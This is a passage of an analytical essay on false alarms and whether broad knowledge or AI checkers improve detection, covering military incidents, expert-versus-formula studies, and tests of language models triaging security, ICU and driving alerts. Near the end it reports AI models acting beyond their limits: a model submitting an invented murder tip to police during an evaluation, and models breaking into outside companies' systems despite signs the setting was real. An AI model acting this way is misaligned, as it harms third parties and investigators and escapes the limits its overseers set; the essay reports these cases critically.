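The crew were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said they were under severe stress. In the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*, he explained that Rogers never received the clear evidence he thought he needed that the aircraft had not come to join the fight. Requiring proof that an aircraft is harmless amounts to setting a very low threshold for treating it as a threat, which a captain may reasonably do when failing to recognize a real attack could sink the ship.

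Iran accused the United States of shooting down the airliner on purpose. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that the official investigation rejected this. Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines* says the Navy feared the investigation would discredit Aegis, but the investigation found that the operators had misread the data. This separates human error from machine error a little too cleanly, because the ship's large screens did not show altitude. The crew had to read it from smaller displays and work out for themselves whether the aircraft was climbing.

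Still, this case seriously challenges the view that broad knowledge protects against false alarms. The crew knew that they were in a battle, that Iran had F-14s, and that the aircraft had taken off from an airfield with both civilian and military traffic. Broad knowledge had led Petrov to doubt a frightening display, but here it made a harmless aircraft seem dangerous. A simple program could have compared successive altitudes and displayed the word "climbing". It could not have proved that the aircraft was an airliner, because an attacker can also climb, but it would have corrected the crew's worst mistake.

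The different judgement on the Sides fits another of Scharre's arguments for keeping people involved. People in the same situation often reach different conclusions, so thousands of them are very unlikely to make the same mistake in the same way, whereas identical machines probably will. This is a good argument, but it supports variety rather than general intelligence. A thousand copies of one general AI system would lose the benefit, while several narrow programs built by different teams would keep some of it. Variety also helps only if the correct judgement reaches whoever is about to fire, which did not happen in the Gulf.

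### Formulas against experts

One failure aboard one ship is weak evidence of how people and rules compare in general. Psychologists have studied that question since 1954, when Paul Meehl published a book comparing the predictions of clinicians with those of simple statistical formulas. The formulas did at least as well in nearly every study he found.

In 2000 William Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies that compared formulas with experts on questions of health and behaviour. The formulas were clearly more accurate in 63 studies, the experts in 8, and the two were about equal in the other 65. Training and experience did not measurably help the experts, and interviewing the person concerned increased the formulas' advantage. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes Meehl's later summary that no more than 5 percent of these studies favoured the clinician.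 The actual share is slightly higher, at about 6 percent.

Meehl knew the obvious reply and gave a famous example of it. A formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema on Friday, as he nearly always does. An observer who knows that the professor has just broken his leg can overrule the formula and be right. The broken leg is an unlisted condition, and recognising how it affects a trip to the cinema takes knowledge from outside the task. Meehl therefore accepted something very close to the argument's third premise.

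But people see too many broken legs. Suppose a formula gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no predictions right. An expert notices the one real exception but also sees five that are not there. Overruling the formula in all six cases corrects the real exception. Among the other five, the formula was probably right about four, so overruling it spoils four correct predictions and fixes one wrong one. Accuracy drops from 80 to 78 percent, even though the expert found the only broken leg. Likewise, if engineers give the driverless car the judgement to decide that a red light is stuck, it will sometimes drive through one that is working.

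The evidence from medical diagnosis is more balanced. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) covers 31 studies of 13 conditions, with 46 comparisons between rules and doctors' own judgement. In 36 comparisons, rules and doctors missed about the same share of patients with the disease. The rules missed fewer in two, but only by raising more false alarms, and missed more in the other eight. The review concludes that the rules were rarely superior. Much of the difference between a rule and a doctor may therefore come from how much evidence each requires before diagnosing the disease.

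None of these studies tests the argument directly. They compare rules and experts on cases that recur often enough to count, while the argument concerns cases that nobody has seen before. The eight studies that favoured experts are suggestive because their only common feature was that the experts received more information than the formula did. That fits the role of the launch notification in 1995. The research undermines the assumption that putting a general intelligence in charge will improve the average decision. Letting an expert overrule a machine helps only if the expert is right more often than the machine when they disagree.

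### Which rescues become famous

Stories such as Petrov's give a misleading impression of how people and machines compare, because they leave out the harmless signals, such as clouds and lorries, that the machine correctly rejected. Suppose a detector and an officer are equally good at their jobs, each rejecting 99 percent of the harmless signals they receive, and the detector checks first. Out of a million harmless signals, the detector rejects 990,000 and passes 10,000 to the officer, who rejects 9,900. The record then contains 9,900 cases of a person correcting a machine and none of a machine correcting a person, purely because of the order of the checks.

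The record is also incomplete. Nobody counted the American system's computer errors before June 1980. False warnings during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 were almost unknown for many years, according to the National Security Archive, and the Soviet alarm of 1983 became public only in the 1990s. The nuclear expert Bruce Blair wrote that American warning failures continued after 1980 without setting off any alerts.

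The most important gap in the evidence is the lack of nuclear false alarms that ended in war. If officers had believed one and started a nuclear war, there might be no historians to compare the cases. Every known nuclear false alarm therefore ended well, however good or bad the people involved were. Fields where mistakes are survivable give a fairer sample, which includes the Vincennes, the Patriot batteries in Iraq and the Korean airliner of 1983, as well as the rescues.

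### Did the system work in 1980?

Hart and Goldwater concluded that in June 1980 "the total system worked properly". The electronics produced false information, but people recognised it and nobody did anything irreversible. On this view, a false alarm is not a failure of the whole system if the people in it recognise the error in time.

The sociologist Charles Perrow was much more pessimistic about such systems. In *Normal Accidents* he argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody can fully foresee and are also "tightly coupled", meaning that one failure quickly causes the next and leaves no time to intervene.

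His main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant on 28 March 1979, which Scharre retells. A leaking seal caused two cooling pumps to shut down. The emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown it. A relief valve then stuck open, and its light failed too. All of this took 13 seconds. The control room had about 2,000 alarms. The operators needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the open one. They had general intelligence, but some of their instruments were wrong and they had no way of knowing which ones.

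Scott Sagan, who applied Perrow's theory to nuclear weapons, pointed out that the false alerts of 1979 and 1980 might have gone worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis. According to the National Security Archive, he also thought defence officials had persuaded themselves that the system was foolproof. This is slightly unfair to Defense Secretary Brown, who told the president to expect another false alert. But Brown was also certain that people would always stop a false alert in time, and Sagan attacked that belief.

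The two sides agree that false alerts will recur, as the senators also wrote, but disagree about whether people will keep catching them. The record is too short to settle that. Officers reached the right conclusion in all four threat assessment conferences of 1979 and 1980, but even with a 50 percent chance of misjudging each one, they would have got all four right one time in 16.

Both sides could be right, over different periods. Suppose there are two serious false alerts a year, and people have a 1 percent chance of failing to stop each one. They will almost certainly stop the next one, as the senators would expect, but the chance of at least one failure over 40 years is 55 percent. If the chance of failing to stop each alert were 1 in 10,000, the 40-year chance would be under 1 percent. Perrow's theory does not establish which rate is closer to the truth, and no quiet period, however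 long, could refute a claim that an accident will happen eventually. Sagan's argument is more useful because he identifies circumstances, such as a crisis, that would make failure more likely.

If Perrow is right, a more intelligent component might not help much. Scharre notes that more sophisticated systems cope with a wider range of situations, but their operators find it harder to predict what they will do. A general intelligence in the warning system could recognise a research rocket and still interact with the rest of the system in ways nobody had foreseen. Hart and Goldwater similarly doubted that anyone could write checklists for every possible scenario, and asked whether the officers' training gave them the right balance between following a checklist and using their own judgement.

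### Weak, middle and strong conclusions

People draw both weak and strong conclusions from this argument. The weak conclusion is that narrow automation will sometimes raise false alarms that it cannot recognise as false. The premises support this, and the Moon, the sunlit clouds and the Norwegian rocket are all examples. But people sometimes do the same, so it is no reason to replace automation with people, or people with automation.

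A middle position is that someone or something with broad knowledge should check an alarm before it leads to serious and irreversible harm. The evidence supports this when the checker has time, information the detector did not use, and the power to stop the action. American officers had all three in November 1979. The crew of the Vincennes had very little time, and the pilots of the 737 MAX had to counteract a system that had already acted. Where these conditions cannot be met, limiting what the machine can do is safer than adding a checker. The broad knowledge can also come from outside the detector, such as from an officer or an engineer who thinks of connecting the radar to a list of announced launches.

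These failures do not show that automating safety-critical detection should wait until machines have general intelligence. Automatic brakes sometimes stop a car when nothing is in the way, but they roughly halve the number of crashes into the vehicle ahead, so people would die while carmakers waited. Earthquake warnings would be useless if a person had to approve them first. Anyone who argues for waiting on a particular task would have to show that unlisted causes are common or harmful enough to outweigh the benefits of automation, and that a general intelligence would do better with the same evidence in the same time.

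Automatic nuclear retaliation easily meets the first of these requirements, since a single false alarm could outweigh any benefit, but it is much less clear that it meets the second. A general intelligence with a few seconds and one screen would also have to guess, which is why Smith wanted to slow the weapons down rather than make the computers more intelligent.

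## What general-purpose AI models change

Large language models such as GPT, Gemini and Claude can read the kind of written notice that would have explained the Norwegian rocket of 1995, which radar software cannot. They learn from enormous amounts of text, and often images, so one of them could connect a radar track with a letter about a research launch even if nobody had programmed that link. Researchers disagree about whether this amounts to general intelligence, but engineers can already have such a model check a narrow detector's output and count the model's mistakes.

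### How a model checks an alarm

The detector works as before and raises an alarm. Software then sends the model information that the detector's rule did not use, such as the raw readings, earlier alarms from the same source and a list of planned tests. In more elaborate versions, the model can search the records itself. The model classifies the alarm as true, false or needing a person's decision. Since true alarms normally go to a person too, the model's main decision is whether to pass an alarm on or close it.

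The model receives only what the detector has flagged, so it cannot recover a miss. The combined rates are

hit rate = detector's hit rate × share of true alarms the model passes on

false-alarm rate = detector's false-alarm rate × share of false alarms the model passes on

If the detector's threshold stays the same, a model that checks its alarms cannot raise the hit rate and may lower it. A model that dismissed every alarm would remove all the false ones along with all the true ones, so the number of false alarms removed means little without the number of true alarms lost.

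### Attacks on computer networks

The clearest measurements come from computer security, because its analysts face huge numbers of alerts and researchers can replay recorded attacks. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, 1,247 alerts from a recorded four-day attack scenario. The attack had caused 225 of the alerts, and harmless activity had caused the other 1,022. The model could search the surrounding records before judging each alert.

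The researchers tried five common ways of organising the work. In the simplest, the model ran up to three searches and then answered. In others, it used the results of each search to plan the next, took a majority vote among three investigations, or reviewed its own answer. The simplest did best, but all five dismissed at least 40 percent of the attack alerts.

They then built a system called AIDA, which divides the work among separate instances of the model. One investigates and commits itself to an answer. Another challenges the answer without seeing the reasoning behind it. A third judges between them, and needs stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to pass it on. The published rates correspond to these counts:

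| Checker | False alarms passed on, out of 1,022 | Attack alerts dismissed, out of 225 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,022 | 0 |
| One pass with a few searches | 1 | 91 |
| Model questions its own answer | 69 | 158 |
| AIDA | 12 | 7 |

The model dismissed many of the attacks after searching for related activity and finding nothing. The version that planned its searches step by step dismissed 98.6 percent of attack alerts when it found no records at all, compared with 30.3 percent when at least one search found something. An empty search is good evidence of safety only if an attack would have left traces where the model looked. Likewise, the lack of radar detections in Petrov's case in 1983 was good evidence only if the radars would have detected real missiles.

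When the model questioned its own answers, it corrected 25 mistakes but changed 132 correct decisions to wrong ones. AIDA's judge overturned the investigator 31 times and was right every time, although a smaller test could not show that adding the challenger to the judge helped.

The two best checkers suit different purposes. Suppose each kept its accuracy when checking the detector that raises 99 true and 10,000 false alarms a year. The simple one would pass on about 59 true alarms and 10 false ones, a precision of 86 percent. AIDA would pass on 96 true and 117 false, a precision of 45 percent. With 37 more true alarms and 107 more false ones, AIDA would be the better choice if a miss did more than about three times as much harm as a false alarm.

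The test is less favourable to general-purpose models than AIDA's score suggests. A filter that passed on only the alerts from two rules about web-server errors would have dismissed 5 of the 225 attack alerts and let through no false alarms, beating AIDA on both counts. Nobody could have chosen that filter without knowing which alerts came from the attack, and it would probably fail against a different attack. In a second scenario, AIDA, with the same instructions, dismissed only 1 of 20 attack alerts and passed on 2 false alarms. This is better evidence of what broad knowledge adds, though the sample is small.

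A single attack can also trigger many alerts, so dismissing one of them does not always hide the attack. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) therefore counted whole attacks in a simulated company modelled on Google's published descriptions of its own systems. In a two-day run, the detectors found 39 of 73 attacks and raised 32.7 false alarms a day. When Google's Gemini 4 checked every alert, false alarms fell to 3.3 a day, but the model dismissed every alert for 12 of the 39 attacks. A smaller, cheaper Gemini model reduced false alarms to 2.7 a day but dismissed every alert for 17 attacks.

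Canale got much better results by limiting which alerts the model could close. A fixed rule sent the most suspicious alerts straight to analysts. The model could close any other alert only if it classified the alert as harmless with a reported confidence of at least 90 percent. Over three simulated periods, the detectors found 127 of 209 attacks, with 17.8 false alarms a day. Only 25 of the 127 depended on the model's answer. Gemini 4 missed none of those 25 and cut false alarms to 5.8 a day. In three new periods, false alarms were again 5.8 a day, but the model missed 4 of the 23 attacks that depended on it.

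These figures are probably optimistic because the simulated company, unlike real ones, records everything. The whole system detected only 17 percent of attacks of the kinds Canale had held out while tuning it. Much of that loss came from the tuned detection rules, which run before the model and missed most of those attacks. Adding a broadly knowledgeable checker after a brittle detector does not make the detector itself more robust.

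### What the training rewards

Canale also trained a small model to check alerts, and the arithmetic of its rewards shows how training can set a threshold without anyone choosing one. The model earned 1 point for closing a false alarm and lost 1 for closing an attack. Sending an alert to a person earned half a point if it was an attack and nothing if it was not. If p is the probability of an attack, the average rewards are

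closing: (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p

sending to a person: 0.5p

Closing an alert has the higher expected value whenever p, the probability that the alert is a real attack, is below 0.4. Under the cost rule for alarms, that cut-off is right only if dismissing an attack is just one and a half times as bad as a false alarm, and few security teams would accept that ratio.

Before this stage of training, the model wrongly closed 36 percent of alerts for kinds of attack that were new to it; afterwards, it wrongly closed 43 to 86 percent, depending on the run. The rewards are a plausible cause of the increase, but Canale could not confirm this. A fivefold penalty for closing an attack alert gave mixed results.

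The trained models also gave a confidence of 90 percent for every answer, right or wrong, because all their training examples used that number. A rule that lets a model close alerts only when its reported confidence is high can't screen out wrong answers if that confidence is always high.

*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) reports better results from models newer than GPT-4.1 on two small sets of security alerts. In a set of 100, Claude 4.5 Sonnet recognised all 50 true alerts and 46 of the 50 false ones. In a set of 35, GPT-5 recognised all 30 false alerts and 4 of the 5 true ones, but five true alerts are far too few to estimate a miss rate. Tsegai and colleagues point out that these tests also supplied the relevant network recording, whereas in their own test the model had to find the evidence. Better models may explain some of the difference in results, but finding the right evidence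 is probably harder than judging it.

### Hospital wards and school cameras

In intensive care, a language model can read nurses' notes, laboratory results and treatment records together, while a bedside monitor's fixed limits don't take them into account. *A Proactive Longitudinal Clinical Agent for ICU Monitoring* (2026) describes ICU-Guardian, a group of language-model programs that keeps a running record of each patient and consults clinical guidelines. ICU-Guardian raises its own alerts instead of checking a monitor's alarms.

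The developers replayed 317.5 days of patient records from three databases, hiding everything that happened after each decision point. ICU-Guardian had a higher F1 score than the other systems compared, which included fixed rules, conventional machine learning and five simpler language-model programs. F1 combines precision and hit rate, so a higher score could come from fewer false alarms, fewer misses or both. Physicians who did not know which system had raised an alert judged 82.6 percent of ICU-Guardian's alert times appropriate, and these were typically hours before treatment.

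That is promising for detecting slow deterioration. But the system reviewed patients about once an hour, so it could not replace an alarm for cardiac arrest. A replay also cannot show whether nurses would respond differently or patients would do better.

Replacing the human reviewers with a perfect model would have made no difference at Kenwood High School, because the reviewers had already cancelled the gun detector's alert when the principal reported it. A model given the same frame as the detector would have had the same ambiguous image of a hand and an object to judge. It might have done better with the seconds of video before and after.

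### Traffic lights on a lorry

Researchers tried using language models to check self-driving systems before the current generation of models existed. A lorry carrying traffic lights to a building site can confuse a self-driving car, because the car's software correctly recognises the lights even though they aren't controlling traffic. A monitor that looks for unfamiliar inputs may miss the problem, because lorries and traffic lights are both familiar.

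In *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (2023), Elhafsi and colleagues had a language model reason step by step about which objects in a scene might mislead the driving software. In simulated driving and a robot object-handling task, its explanations generally agreed with human reasoning. The model's training had already given it general information about what lorries carry, so nobody had to write a rule for lorries transporting traffic lights.

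Reasoning in words takes time, so *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (2024) added a faster check before it. A language or image model turns each scene into a list of numbers, and the program compares them with the numbers from ordinary scenes. A large difference sets off an alarm, and a slower model reasons about what to do only after an alarm. The driving tests again included a lorry with an inactive traffic light. The faster check lost some of the language model's understanding, and in early trials, fast comparisons based on written scene descriptions were no more accurate than GPT-4V, a 2023 model that reasoned about the pictures at length.

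### Seconds that a warning cannot spare

AIDA took 12.7 seconds per alert on average. In Canale's tests, Gemini 4 added 6.1 seconds and the smaller Gemini model 0.9. An analyst who may not open an alert for an hour will not notice such delays. For other detectors they would use up most of the warning:

| Delay | Distance a car covers at 80 km/h | Warning left in Santee (8 s) | Warning left in San Diego (14 s) |
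|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 seconds | 20 metres | 7 seconds | 13 seconds |
| 6.1 seconds | 136 metres | 2 seconds | 8 seconds |
| 12.7 seconds | 282 metres | None | 1 second |

The last two columns apply the delays to the 2025 Julian earthquake. Models will get faster, and a delay of 0.9 seconds might already be tolerable for a distant city, but a model could do little in that time except recheck the readings the software already has. It would be more useful after the first alert, when it could help decide whether to cancel that alert, or between earthquakes, when it could search the records for stations that share a data link.

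### Mistakes that the checker shares

A checker helps most when its errors are unrelated to the detector's, and copies of one model are not independent of each other. In the test by Tsegai and colleagues, five ways of organising GPT-4.1, all using the same records, dismissed the same 26 attack alerts. Given how many alerts each version dismissed, unrelated mistakes would have led all five to dismiss only about 9 of the same attack alerts. Most of the other attack alerts were dismissed by at least one version but not all five, so the versions' mistakes were also far from identical.

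Some alarms don't contain enough information to distinguish an attack from harmless activity. Three of the 225 attack alerts were based on log entries that were identical to harmless ones apart from the time and a process number, and AIDA dismissed all three. Even a more capable model would need some other record to classify them correctly.

A model can also give a persuasive reason for a wrong answer. In one case, AIDA's investigator reported 95 percent confidence that an attacker was using a stolen account, because seven logins had arrived within three minutes. The logins were harmless, and a mail program that keeps reconnecting produces the same pattern. The judge closed the alert because there were no failed logins and no logins from outside the network, which a hurried person might not have checked.

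### A false tip to the police

Models that can act as well as answer can raise false alarms themselves. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an invented tip about a real unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic disclosed the case in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), along with others in which its models had exploited a software flaw or worked around restrictions, and said the cases had "minimal real-world impact". Unlike a car that brakes for a shadow, Haiku 4.5 was not responding to a false detection, so its action was unintended in a broader sense.

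Anthropic had set the model to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page had a form for tips about a killing. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the scene, though the website gave no description. The model's instructions prohibited logins, new accounts, personal data, purchases and destructive submissions, but not forms in general.

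This looks like the familiar problem of the condition that nobody listed. According to the argument for general intelligence, broad knowledge should solve it. A model that can write a plausible witness statement has surely learned what police use such statements for, yet this one submitted the form anyway. A system therefore has to act on its understanding of a situation as well as have it.

The site had sent the tip to spam, and nobody forwarded it to investigators. If an ordinary spam filter was responsible, a narrow program stopped a general-purpose model's false alarm, though such a filter could just as easily discard a real witness's tip. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that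 the police learned of it nine days later and called the delay unacceptable. Anthropic is changing its training, and it has also switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can show that its monitoring catches such behaviour. Switching off access resembles the limits engineers put on brakes and flight controls, and it works whether or not the model's judgement improves.

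In a more serious set of incidents, models misjudged whether their surroundings were real. During cybersecurity exercises in 2026, Claude models broke into outside companies' systems after being told in their instructions that they were in a simulation. Anthropic reported in September that when it altered one record to make the real setting clearer, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, while acknowledging a greater chance of real harm. At NORAD in 1979, people briefly mistook a simulation for a real attack. A model checking missile warnings could make the opposite mistake and dismiss a real attack as an exercise.

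### Nuclear warning and nuclear launch

AI could be used in a nuclear command system to analyse warnings or to take part in the decision to launch. In analysis, it might sort infrared detections, compare a track with announced rocket launches, or list checks for the officers to make. In the launch decision, it would recommend or order the use of weapons.

Governments have been clearest about launch decisions. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but their statement did not deal with warning systems. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France had gone further, pledging to keep people involved in actions critical to "informing" such decisions, which plainly include warning, and in actions critical to carrying them out. Their pledge still allows officers to use AI, as long as people remain involved. Russia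 had made no comparable public pledge when Biden and Xi met.

General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said in 2024 that AI would help his staff process data faster but must never make the decisions. Nobel laureates and nuclear experts who met in Chicago in July 2025 were more worried, and called on nuclear-armed states to strengthen human control over all nuclear command and control. Later that year the United Nations General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in these systems, though several nuclear-armed states voted against it.

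Delay is a smaller obstacle in missile warning than in earthquake warning. NORAD needed three minutes to give the all-clear on 3 June 1980, so officers would have time for a check that takes 13 seconds. Scharre's proposal, to have an AI system argue that an alarm is false, would fit into those three minutes. But in the computer security results, models readily treated a search that found nothing as proof of safety, and a model asked to argue that an alarm is false will probably find an argument during a real attack too. A second model could therefore argue that the attack is real, and officers could judge between the two.

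Exercises could give some idea of how often such a system would dismiss a real attack, but a model might recognise them as exercises.

Analysis also becomes harder to separate from decision as time runs short. A president who has ten minutes and a confidently worded, model-written summary formally makes the decision, but the model has selected most of the evidence. Pledges about who decides do not address that. It would be safer to let the model suggest checks but not raise or close an alarm, and to keep the satellite and radar data on separate displays that officers can read without the model.
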